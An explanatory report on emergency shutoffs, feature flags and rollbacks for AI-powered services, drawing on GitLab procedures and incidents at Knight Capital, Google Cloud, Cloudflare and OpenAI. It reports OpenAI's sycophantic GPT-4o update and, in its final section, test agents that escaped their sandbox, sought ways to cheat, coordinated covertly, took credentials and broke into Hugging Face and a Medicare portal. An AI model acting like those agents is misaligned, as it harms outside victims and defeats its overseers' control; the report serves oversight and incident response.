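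| How to reverse it | Same command with "false" | Delete the new entries and wait for the next release | Another release |

GitLab gives no step for checking that the override worked, so the engineer would have to borrow the log search.

These procedures work better for outages than for harmful answers. In GitLab's example of an override, the engineer moves chat from Google's cloud service to Amazon's but keeps the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. That would restore service if Google's had failed. If the model had started giving dangerous advice, it would probably do the same on Amazon's servers, and the responder would need to switch to a different model, restore an earlier prompt or stop using a model.

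### A flag with four settings

The furniture retailer can build a control for both kinds of failure. Its program reads a flag before answering each message and chooses among normal, restricted, fallback and off:

```
mode = read_flag("assistant_mode")

if mode == "normal":
    reply = provider_model(message, tools=[order_lookup, refund])
elif mode == "restricted":
    reply = provider_model(message, tools=[order_lookup])
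elif mode == "fallback":
    reply = backup_model(message, tools=[])
else:
    reply = contact_form()
```

In restricted mode, the assistant can look up orders but can't pay refunds. In fallback mode, a model from a second provider answers general questions. Customers get the contact form in any other case, including when someone misspells the mode.

Someone responding to an incident at 2 AM should be able to choose a fallback mode prepared in advance, because designing one then takes too long. *The Kill Switch Nobody Wired Because the Feature Never Failed*, a post on an individual's engineering blog (tianpan.co), suggests switching to another model when the provider returns a burst of errors, and declining more questions or showing fixed text when the AI confidently makes things up.

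The check has to run on the server. GitLab tells its developers that hiding a button is not enough and that the code behind it needs a flag too. GitLab documents a gap of this kind in its own settings. If a customer runs GitLab on its own servers and one group turns code completion off, older editor plugins keep sending that group's requests and the server still answers them. The retailer's refund tool should read the flag itself just before paying, because a conversation that began in normal mode may still try to use the tool.

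### How much to cut

A responder who turns off the whole assistant also stops thousands of correct answers about deliveries. The retailer can build smaller cuts.

| Cut | When it helps | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Whole assistant | Nobody knows the cause yet | Every question goes to staff |
| Model version | Answers changed after a provider's update | The older version's known faults return |
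| Prompt | A new sentence caused the answers | Other fixes in the same prompt disappear |
| Single tool | Wrong payments | The assistant may still promise refunds |
| One customer | Bad data in that customer's account | Others stay exposed if the diagnosis is wrong |

Developers have to add each of these cuts in advance. GitLab's staff can turn a flag on for one customer or for a quarter of all users. If the flag is on for everyone, they can't turn it off for one customer unless the developers have already added a second flag for exceptions.

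*Your AI Feature Needs a Kill Switch That Isn't a Deploy*, a tianpan.co blog post, argues that most real incidents call for narrow shutoffs, but gives no figures. A narrow shutoff also depends on a correct diagnosis, so while the cause is unknown, the responder should start with a broad one and then restore one part at a time.

### When the program cannot read the flag

Developers have to decide beforehand what a program does if the flag service fails. GitLab's flags are off by default, which for a failover flag means using the usual provider. Once a feature has fully launched, however, GitLab recommends that editor plugins and other outside programs that depend on its flag assume the flag is on. Otherwise customers could lose a working feature when GitLab removes the flag. The same rule would be dangerous for a kill switch, because the assistant would come back on whenever the flag service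 failed.

The retailer can have each server save the last mode it read. If a server in normal mode can't reach the flag service for 15 minutes, it switches to restricted mode. A server in fallback or off mode stays there, because switching it to restricted would bring back the model that someone had shut off. A new server with no saved mode starts in restricted. During a long flag service outage, customers lose automatic refunds, but the assistant still answers their questions.

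### Caches and open conversations

Changing the flag does not immediately change everything that users see. GitLab's *Operational runbook for quickly rotating instances* describes an incident in which engineers had to replace running copies of the AI Gateway by hand because the old ones held outdated information in memory. Customers can restrict which models their staff use, but an access token issued before the change may work for up to another hour, according to GitLab's *Agent Platform AI models*.

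Changing the default model can also miss users who chose a model themselves. On 13 June 2026, the day after Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5, GitLab chat users who had selected it received errors. GitLab deployed a fix that removed the model from the service, but those users still had to choose another one manually (GitLab, *2026-06-13*, 2026).

The retailer has two similar problems. If it stores common answers to save money, it must delete the stored copies, or customers will keep getting the wrong returns policy after the model that wrote it is shut off. Open conversations contain earlier replies, which the program sends to the backup model along with the next message. If one of those replies contains a promise of a 60-day return, the backup may repeat it. Starting a new conversation avoids this, but the customer has to explain the problem again.

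Background jobs need their own control, and GitLab has one kind of flag that postpones a type of job and another that discards it. Staff can restart postponed jobs gradually, first 10% and then 50%. An agent partway through a long task is harder to stop, because commands it has already started may keep running.

### Whether the fallback can take over

GitLab normally sends 75% of code completion requests to one provider, Fireworks, and 25% to Google's Vertex service. If Fireworks fails, an engineer can direct everything to Vertex. However, Vertex accepts at most 2.2 million input tokens (the pieces of text that models process) per minute in each region, while demand in the European Union peaks at about 5.4 million, so about 60% of requests there would fail at the busiest time. GitLab warns its engineers about this limit in the instructions. In September 2024, Anthropic's service rejected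 requests because of a limit on GitLab's account that GitLab could not see, according to GitLab's *AI-related Incidents*.

A company should compare its backup's limit with its own demand in its busiest hour. Other customers of the failed provider may be moving to the same backup. If the backup is too small, the program can reserve it for the most important requests.

The backup also needs its own prompts. GitLab's *Model Switching* explains that the AI Gateway looks for prompts written for the new model's family and uses general ones if it finds none. A switch can therefore succeed even if nobody has tested the new model with the prompts it receives. The retailer can test the backup with the 200 invented complaints it already sends its assistant every night.

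Under its *AI Continuity Plan*, GitLab gives customers 30 days' notice before a new AI vendor may process their data, and it plans a small test before switching to a replacement model. A company that has a contract with only one provider can't follow such a plan during an outage, so it needs a fallback that doesn't use a model.

### Who may act at night

An engineer who finds the right command may still hesitate for fear of overstepping. The retailer already lets the duty manager turn the assistant off at any hour. To prevent hesitation earlier in an incident, it can also let the on-call responder switch the assistant to restricted or fallback mode without asking anyone. The manager and the responder must each tell the owner afterwards, and only the owner may return the assistant to normal.

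The responder also needs access to Vault. GitLab staff who lack it must ask the IT department, which could take longer than the override itself. The chat bot also blocks engineers from turning on flags while an incident of severity 1 or 2 (the most serious levels) is open. The loss of Claude Fable 5 was only severity 3, below that threshold. Engineers change provider by turning on the failover flag, so they should find out beforehand whether the block applies to it. GitLab's *Feature Flags* says that if the chat bot stops working, an engineer with server access can turn a flag off directly and then tell colleagues, so someone with that access has to be on call.

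### Counting the harmful answers

The number of people who receive a harmful answer depends on how quickly staff notice, decide and switch:

harmful answers = harmful answers per minute × (detection + decision + switching time)

Suppose a busier company's assistant gives 600 answers a minute and 2% of them, or 12 a minute, are harmful. Staff take 20 minutes to notice the problem and 10 to decide what to do. If the change then needs a 45-minute release, the assistant gives 12 × 75 = 900 harmful answers. If it needs only a flag that takes one minute, the assistant gives 12 × 31 = 372.

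| Preparation | Detection | Decision | Switching | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release only | 20 min | 10 min | 45 min | 900 |
| Override like GitLab's, at its slowest | 20 min | 10 min | 5 min | 420 |
| Flag | 20 min | 10 min | 1 min | 372 |
| Flag, and the responder may act alone | 20 min | 1 min | 1 min | 264 |
| Flag, and better monitoring | 5 min | 10 min | 1 min | 192 |
| Flag, with both improvements | 5 min | 1 min | 1 min | 84 |
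| Release, with both improvements | 5 min | 1 min | 45 min | 612 |

With the flag, 360 of the 372 harmful answers occur before anyone acts, so an instant switch would prevent only 12 more. Once it has the flag, the company gains most by noticing problems sooner and settling who may decide to switch. But if the team has to wait for a release, the AI feature still gives 612 harmful answers, even when the team notices and decides in six minutes.

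To teach developers to watch the monitoring graphs, GitLab's staff show a real one in which a measure of performance began to fall after someone turned on a flag at 09:46. Turning the flag off takes a one-line command, but detection or the decision to act was slow, and the flag stayed on for 45 minutes, until 10:31.

The formula treats all harmful answers as equal and leaves out any from the backup model. If the company uses a backup for four hours while it looks for the cause, and 0.5% of the backup's answers are harmful, customers receive another 600 × 0.005 × 240 = 720 harmful answers, almost twice the 372 from the original fault. The company may do better to turn the assistant off than to rely on an untested backup.

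### What the switches cost

GitLab once had a failover flag for code completion too. The engineer who proposed it warned in *add failover solution for code completion* that it would stop working after a planned software change. According to GitLab's current instructions, the flag no longer changes the model and only sends requests by a different route. An engineer working from old notes could turn it on, see no error, and leave every request with the failed provider. To limit outdated flags, GitLab gives most flags a maximum life of two to six months. Flags for operational emergencies can stay longer, but staff must review them every 12 months and write instructions for their use. The retailer should likewise exclude its kill switch from any automatic clean-up of old flags and test it every quarter.

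The retailer's four modes, two model versions, two prompts and a separate refund flag allow 32 combinations (4 × 2 × 2 × 2). GitLab asks developers to test each flag both on and off, but few teams test every combination of flags. The retailer can reduce the number by limiting responders to a short list of tested configurations.

A responder who is allowed to act alone will sometimes turn off an assistant that is working properly. The retailer should accept some of these mistakes without blaming anyone, because staff who expect blame will wait longer next time, and a faulty assistant will give more harmful answers while they wait.

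A sudden shutoff itself harms people who depend on the service. A deaf customer may use the assistant because she can't use the telephone line, and GitLab's users may have built their working day around code generation. The fallback needs to include at least one way to reach a person in writing, and the status page should explain what has stopped and what to use instead.

### Automatic triggers

A program can change the mode without waiting for a person, and gateway software already commonly does this for outages. kgateway's *Model failover* describes moving requests to another model when the first goes down or slows. A program can easily detect an outage because requests fail or take too long, but harmful answers are harder to detect because they arrive on time and without errors. To catch them, tianpan.co suggests watching for sudden changes in the length of answers or the share of refusals,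 and running a fixed set of test questions every five or ten minutes.

The company whose assistant gives 600 answers a minute could send it 100 test questions every five minutes and have another program check the replies for harm. Suppose the checks are always right, and the assistant gives harmful replies to 0.1% of questions when healthy and 2% when faulty. The company must choose how many harmful replies in one test will trigger the fallback.

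| Harmful replies needed | Chance that one test catches the fault | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | About 27 a day |
| 2 | 60% | More than one a day |
| 3 | 32% | About one every three weeks |

Even the strictest of these settings takes about 13 minutes on average to detect the fault. If switching takes one minute and no time is spent on a decision, customers receive about 168 harmful answers instead of 372. This is a strong argument for automatic triggers, and tianpan.co recommends telling staff only after the switch.

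Real tests would do worse, because programs that grade replies make mistakes and a fixed set of questions misses faults that appear only in other conversations. An attacker who knows what sets off the trigger could use it to shut down the service. An automatic switch can also turn a small fault into an outage by moving every customer at once to a backup that has room for only 40% of them.

Automation therefore makes the most sense where a mistaken switch does little damage and waiting does a lot. The retailer could have its program withdraw the refund tool if refunds in an hour reach five times the usual total, because customers can wait a few hours for money but the retailer may never recover wrong payments. It could also let the program move the assistant to a backup that has enough capacity and has passed the nightly test. A person should decide whether to turn the assistant off entirely,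 since customers would then lose the service. A person should also restore normal operation, because the program may bring back the faulty model as soon as the tests improve by chance, then switch it off again a few minutes later.

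## Shutoffs that were missing, slow or faulty

GitLab estimates how long each of its switches takes, but an estimate may be wrong in a real emergency, and a switch may not work at all. For four incidents, the company or its regulator has published enough detail to time the response. The first three involved share-trading software, a cloud provider's checks on incoming requests, and a web firewall. Only the last involved a language model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered users. The flags and rollbacks that control an AI system are also ordinary software, so they can fail in the same ways.

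### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. A flag on an order could activate a SMARS function called Power Peg, which used a counter to stop when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of SMARS without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer stop if it were activated.

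In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to open on 1 August. The developers reused the Power Peg flag to turn on the new code, and intended to delete the old Power Peg code at the same time. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight SMARS servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the copying, and nobody noticed the mistake.

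The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, reconstructed the morning's events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The times below come from that document and are in New York time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:01 | A Knight system starts emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled"; it sends 97 of these messages before the market opens |
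| 09:30 | The market opens, and the eighth server starts sending orders without stopping |
| Soon after | Senior staff see a large holding build up in an account with a $2 million limit |
| Before 10:15 | Technicians look for the fault while SMARS keeps trading; they remove the new code from the seven working servers, which makes things worse |
| About 10:15 | The orders stop |

In 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million, about $10 million for each minute the orders continued.

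Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned. The $2 million limit was not connected to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, fell behind when trading was heavy, and did not display the limits, so staff watching it had to remember them. Yet Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some of one trading group's strategies.

The technicians tried to fix the problem with a rollback, but it was incomplete. They removed the new code while customers' orders kept arriving with the reused flag, which now activated Power Peg on the seven servers that had been working properly.

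The SEC had adopted its market access rule, which was meant to prevent this kind of failure, in November 2010. Brokers had to comply with most of it from 14 July 2011, more than a year before the incident. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits, and to review those controls regularly. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control at the last point before orders left for the market, such as a comparison of orders entering and leaving SMARS. It also found that Knight's technology staff lacked the clear guidance they needed on when to disconnect a faulty system.

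Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance staff listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked, and concluded that the firm complied. They did not ask what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. A list of existing controls cannot show which ones are missing, so a reviewer also has to start from each system and ask how someone would stop it.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the first the SEC had brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

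### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google had an emergency off control for the code that failed, but its engineers needed 40 minutes to get it working everywhere. The code was part of Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is authorised and within the customer's quota. On 29 May Google added a new quota check and released it one region at a time. The release caused no problems because the new code ran only when a certain kind of policy appeared, and none did.

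At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields was inserted, and Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. In every region, Service Control crashed when it tried to read the blank fields, restarted and crashed again. The table is based on Google's incident report and status updates, which Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) reproduces.

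| Time since the start | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Engineers are working on the incident |
| 10 minutes | They know the cause and begin putting the off control in place |
| 25 minutes | The off control is ready to roll out |
| 40 minutes | The rollout is complete, and smaller regions start to recover |
| About 1 hour | Google posts its first public notice |
| About 2 hours | Every region except us-central1, in Iowa, has recovered |
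| 2 hours 40 minutes to 3 hours | Service Control recovers in us-central1 |
| About 7½ hours | The last product, Vertex AI Online Prediction, recovers |

Google's developers had written the control, which the company calls a "red button", along with the new check, to turn off that one part of Service Control. But engineers still had to prepare it and send it to every region, which took about 30 of the first 40 minutes. Google noticed the problem and found its cause quickly, so a red button that was ready to use would have shortened the outage considerably.

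The new check had a red button but no feature flag. A flag would have let Google turn the check on for its own projects first, then for customers region by region. Google believes it would have found the fault in testing that way. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025), written by a reliability engineer, describes the missing flag as puzzling because, in the engineer's experience, companies build red buttons on top of feature flags. A flag limits how many customers a fault can reach, while a red button helps only after the fault has reached them.

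Full recovery took much longer because many copies of Service Control restarted together in us-central1, one of Google's larger regions, and overloaded the database they all read from. Programmers usually prevent this with randomised exponential backoff, in which each copy waits for a random time before trying again and doubles the longest possible wait after each failure. Service Control lacked adequate backoff, so engineers had to limit how many copies could start and direct some of the load to other databases. Products that depended on Service Control then had to clear their own backlogs.

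The first public notice was late because the outage had also taken down Google's status page. Some customers' own monitoring also failed to warn them because it ran on Google Cloud. According to GitLab's *Incident Review*, its alerts did fire, at 11:06 Pacific time, and its services recovered fully at 13:46, after Google had fixed the problem. Google listed its Gemini models on Vertex among the affected products, so a company that ran both its website and its backup model on Google Cloud could have lost both.

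### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

A kill switch at Cloudflare caused an outage. The company was trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Its firewall had to inspect larger requests, so engineers began gradually raising the size limit. They noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the new limit and, since nobody needed it at the time, decided to turn it off.

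The tool worked through a rule in the firewall. Most rules block a request, log it or let it skip a check, but this one had the action "execute", which runs a second set of rules. Cloudflare has a kill switch for misbehaving rules. Staff followed the standard procedure for using it, and had used it several times before, but never on an "execute" rule (Cloudflare, 2025).

The switch correctly skipped the second set of rules, but a later part of the program failed because it needed their results. Affected websites returned an error instead of a page. The mistake had been in the code for many years, but it could only cause harm when someone skipped a rule of this kind.

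Cloudflare applied the switch at 08:47 UTC, and within a minute it had reached the whole network. Automatic alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50. They reversed the change at 09:11, and service was back to normal at 09:12. The outage lasted about 25 minutes. It affected only customers who were on an older version of Cloudflare's software and used a particular set of firewall rules, and they accounted for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles. The error did not occur in the newer version, where Cloudflare had already rewritten the faulty part in another programming language.

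Reversing the switch took about a minute, but 21 minutes passed between the alerts and the reversal. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a repair plan published two weeks later, explains part of the delay. Cloudflare's own security systems kept staff from reaching the tools they needed, and some internal systems were down because they depended on the failed network. The same thing had happened in a longer outage on 18 November, when some customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page used a Cloudflare product that was also down.

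*Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a post on the reliability blog Surfing Complexity, describes the company as "burned by a system designed to improve reliability". But Cloudflare reports that the same kill switch had helped in earlier incidents, and detailed public reports about switches that work are rare. The outage is a better reason to test kill switches than to do without them.

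The incident also shows a risk of using an emergency route for routine work. The testing tool had no effect on customers, so unless it was delaying the React protection, staff could have turned it off gradually and seen the errors on a few servers first. Cloudflare now wants to release nearly all configuration changes in stages and reverse them automatically if something breaks. It argues that near-instant changes are useful but rarely necessary.

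A kill switch is one of the exceptions, although a short first stage may still be worth the delay. Suppose the company whose faulty assistant gives 12 harmful answers a minute applies its switch to 5% of servers, waits one minute, and then applies it everywhere. Customers receive about 11 extra harmful answers, but the company can find out whether the switch crashes the website before applying it to every server. It should skip the first stage if each harmful answer could kill someone or wipe out their savings.

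By May 2026 Cloudflare had reported in a post that it had finished the work it said would have prevented both outages. Outsiders cannot easily test that claim. In a copy of the post on enggist, Cloudflare describes new backup access to 18 important services, where previously only a handful of people had emergency access, and a drill on 7 April with more than 200 staff. While the work was under way, another outage on 20 February 2026 affected customers who bring their own internet addresses.

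### OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o, April 2025

In the fourth case, the servers ran normally but the model gave bad answers. GPT-4o was then the main model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. OpenAI rolled out an updated version over 24 and 25 April 2025. The update was sycophantic: it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the update confirmed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. It adds that this could be a safety risk for people who rely on ChatGPT emotionally or ask it about their mental health.

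OpenAI monitored the new version over the weekend and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The faulty model was in full use for more than two days before the first fix, and some people were still using it on the fourth day.

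Changing the prompt was a good emergency measure because OpenAI could do it within hours without touching the model. OpenAI still replaced the model afterward, which suggests that it did not trust the new prompt to fix the problem. Accounts differ on how much the original prompt was to blame. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) quotes the OpenAI employee Aidan McLaughlin, who wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". That message told the model to adapt to the user's tone. OpenAI's longer account attributes the problem to the model's training and does not mention the message. Both may have contributed. Willison could compare the two prompts only because an outsider had tricked ChatGPT into revealing them, so the public had no reliable record of the prompts, as with Grok.

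In training, OpenAI scores a model's answers in several ways and adjusts the model towards answers that score well. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. People tend to reward agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the effect of the main score, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

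OpenAI had several kinds of evidence before the release:

- Automated tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness looked good.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though most of their concern was about its tone and style.
- No test that a model had to pass before release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and its written rules for model behaviour discourage it.

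OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The mistake is easy to make because users reward flattery in the short term. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that OpenAI had released a model whose goals differed so clearly from those the company wanted.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the numbers look good, and to give more weight to testers who simply talk to the model. It also planned an early trial for volunteers and promised to announce even small updates, because it had not announced this one. In its first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had also promised to revise how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts for more than immediate reactions.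 These measures should make a bad release less likely, but none of them would make the next rollback faster than 24 hours.

### Testing a switch on every path

Cloudflare's kill switch had worked before, but only on other kinds of rule, so those successes provided no evidence about the case that failed. The error appeared as soon as anyone used the switch on an "execute" rule in the older software, so a single test there would have found it. Cloudflare's report names four kinds of action and two versions of the software, which makes eight combinations, few enough to test them all.

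Google's staged release failed for the same reason. The faulty check was in place for up to two weeks, but no policy triggered it, so the release did not test what the check was meant to do.

The furniture retailer can start by listing every route a customer's request can take to the refund tool. On each route, staff switch refunds off and try to get a $1 refund. The table shows invented results from a first rehearsal.

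| Route | Result with refunds switched off |
|---|---|
| Website chat | Refused, and the customer sees the form |
| Current phone app | Refused, and the customer sees the form |
| Last year's phone app | Paid, because the old app contacts the payment system directly |
| Complaints inbox | Refused, but the program then looks for a refund number, crashes and loses the message |
| Staff console | Refused |

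The switch works on the website, where most people would test it. The old phone app has no working switch, as at Knight. In the complaints inbox, as at Cloudflare, the program correctly skips the refund but then fails in a later step that requires one. Staff would miss this failure if they checked only whether money had moved.

Some faults are less regular. A switch may fail only when the flag service is busy, and then repeated tests provide weaker evidence than people expect. If a switch works in all four quarterly tests in a year, it could still fail in as many as half of all emergencies, because a switch that fails half the time has about a 6% chance of passing four tests in a row. After 20 successes, the chance of failure is probably below 14%:

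0.86 × 0.86 × … (20 times) ≈ 0.05

Automatic nightly tests on a copy of the system would reach 20 tests in less than three weeks. The retailer still needs the quarterly test on the live system, because a copy may lack the old phone app or the real login system. It can limit the disruption by running that test at a quiet hour on one customer in a hundred.

At least some rehearsals should involve the people who will be on call, because the engineer who built the switch already knows where it is and has permission to use it. Someone who has never used it will find out whether the instructions are clear and the login works, and the retailer will learn how long the job takes. The rehearsal is complete only when they have also turned the switch back, since doing that was the fix at Cloudflare.

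The retailer should also rehearse losing its own tools. During the February 2026 outage of Google's Gemini models, Google's AI support agent had problems too because it used those models. If the retailer's staff rely on an AI agent to find the emergency instructions, they need a copy that is printed or stored on another service.

### Retiring flags for good

Knight's developers presumably reused the flag because it was already there and seemed to have no other use. But a flag keeps its old meaning as long as any copy of the old program is running. Some copies, such as phone apps that customers never update, are outside a company's control.

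Suppose the retailer once used a flag named "auto_help" to turn on a test assistant that approved refunds by itself. It abandoned the test and later reused the name for a harmless feature that suggests help articles. When staff turn on the flag, customers with last year's phone app, which still contains the test code, get automatic refunds. The retailer can prevent this by never reusing a flag's name and by deleting the old code before it deletes the flag. Its release program can reject any name on a list of retired flags. The same applies to labels for prompts and models. If "backup" meant one model in March and another in June, a responder following old instructions would switch to the wrong model.

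A flag can also change by accident. On 19 May 2025, a configuration change in Google's service for renting virtual machines mistakenly disabled a feature flag, and the disruption lasted 8 hours and 42 minutes, according to Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2025). The retailer's program should alert the owner whenever a shutoff flag changes, even when nobody has reported an incident.

### Keeping the previous version ready to run

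OpenAI still had the earlier version of GPT-4o but needed a day to return to it. Its only explanation was that it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. A large model runs on many specialised servers, and replacing it on all of them at once would leave none to answer users, so OpenAI probably spent some of that day replacing it in stages.

The retailer faces a small version of this problem with its own message-sorting model. Suppose the model runs on ten servers, at least eight must keep working, and each takes six minutes to load another version. Staff can change only two servers at a time, so a rollback takes five rounds, or 30 minutes, and longer if they have to find the old file first. If one extra server kept the previous version loaded, staff could send the most sensitive messages there immediately while they changed the others.

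Knight's experience shows that staff have to restore the old program's settings and flags as well as the program itself. This is easier if they saved the whole configuration together. They should test the saved configuration when they retire it, because other systems will have changed by the time they need it.

When a provider runs the models, an older version may share a fault with the newer one. On 27 February 2026 Google changed the configuration of a safety filter that all its Gemini models use. Google Cloud reports that customers then had higher error rates for 1 hour and 58 minutes, until engineers reversed the change and added capacity. The affected models ranged from Gemini 2.0 to previews of Gemini 3.0, so switching to an older Gemini version would not have avoided the problem. A previous version is a useful backup when the fault is in the model itself, but a fault in something the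 provider's models share requires a backup that runs elsewhere.

### Planning the return to service

Google's engineers turned off the faulty check within 40 minutes, but the busiest region took another two hours to recover. The retailer could have the same problem when it turns its assistant back on. Suppose 1,200 customers still have a chat window open, and the provider accepts 100 requests a minute from the retailer. If every window retries at the same time, the provider rejects about 1,100 requests, and the windows immediately send them again. If each window instead waits a random time of up to 20 minutes, about 60 requests arrive each minute, well within the limit. The chat window should tell customers about the wait and give them the telephone number.

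Staff should also decide in advance on the conditions for restoring the assistant. At a minimum, they should know which configuration they are restoring and that it has passed the nightly test. They should check the first few hundred answers before they reopen the assistant to everyone, because the problem may have more than one cause. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o, for example, describes several changes that may each have contributed.

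Turning the tool back on can also cause harm that the shutoff had prevented. If the retailer's program stored refund requests while the tool was off, it will try to pay them all when the tool comes back. Some of those customers will already have phoned and got a refund from staff. The program needs to check each stored request against the payment records before paying it, and a person should look at any it cannot match.

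## Stopping agents: OpenAI and the Hugging Face attack of July 2026

When the furniture retailer turns off its refund tool, staff know which program was using it. Agents can be much harder to stop. A company may run thousands at once, and any of them may start further agents, find passwords or leave programs running on other companies' computers. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and OpenAI took nine days to work out that the agents were its own.

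### From the attack to the discovery

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it without some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents escaped their isolated test environment by exploiting flaws in an internal service that supplied software packages. Many of their tasks were probably impossible, and they went to Hugging Face looking for ways to cheat. Between 11 and 13 July, they took control of part of its production systems.

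Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous agent system whose underlying model was still unknown. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On Sunday 19 July, an alert about OpenAI's own systems led its staff to files containing Hugging Face credentials. When they told Hugging Face on 20 July, they learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials in response to the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says this was how OpenAI found out that it was responsible. OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21 July.

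Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

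Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported signs that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's report gives dates for the main ones. The times below are in UTC.

| Date | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet | In early July, the leaders of incident response still do not know how important the board is |
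| 27 June | An alert shows scanning inside the research network | On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | The package service has crashed, and responders find that someone had taken administrator control of it | They take it offline, revoke the agents' credentials and rebuild it; cyber tests resume on 7 July |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert shows unusual activity by accounts tied to the package service | Staff begin stopping the test at 17:37 |

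The last alert arrived at about 5 AM California time on a Sunday. In the five and a half hours before anyone began to stop the test, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

### Which agents, on whose authority, with what access

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for ExploitGym. It knew that it was running ExploitGym, but had much more difficulty establishing which agents had done what. To find the relevant transcripts for METR, OpenAI searched for text such as the name of the folder that held the message board. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no time for each action, and OpenAI told METR that it could not reconstruct the action times in the time available. METR estimated them itself and checked its estimates against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

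The agents' authority was clear at the start, because OpenAI had launched the test and its instructions limited each agent to one specified flaw. But agents on the message board also gave each other work. METR sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received assignments that led back to a single coordinating agent. No one at OpenAI had given that agent authority over the others.

OpenAI could not easily describe the agents' access either. By design, many of them used the same credential for the package service, so a log entry that named only the credential would not show which agent had used it. The agents also held credentials that OpenAI had never issued. On 10 July one agent found in a public dataset 14 credentials that belonged to Hugging Face users, and it posted them on the board for the others.

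Hugging Face's notice named no model, but it mentioned that the attacker's software resembled a security research tool, and OpenAI's responders had found an administrator-level break-in linked to the same test two weeks earlier. A search of the package service's records for traffic to Hugging Face would probably have shown the connection on 17 July, if anyone had thought to run one. In OpenAI's defence, nobody had seen an attack like this before, and the company had built the test environment to have no direct internet access.

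Hugging Face was better prepared in some ways. It had a log of more than 17,000 events and could replace the stolen credentials without help. Its staff first tried to analyse the log with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. They used a model on their own servers instead, and Hugging Face advises other companies to test and approve such a model before they need it.

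### The Medicare portal

OpenAI took even longer to discover an earlier break-in. On 19 June in Australia (18 June in the US), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) quotes the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complaining that the agent "found a way around those blocks". The agent read non-public files and wrote a file to the server, but neither the government nor OpenAI has found evidence that it reached personal data. The portal holds totals, not patient records.

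Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* reports that OpenAI learned of the break-in during a wider review in August, prompted partly by the Hugging Face attack. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026) gives the date as 11 August.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's discovery of its role | 9 days | 54 days |
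| From that discovery to telling the victim | Same day | 30 days |
| Who noticed the break-in first | Hugging Face | OpenAI |

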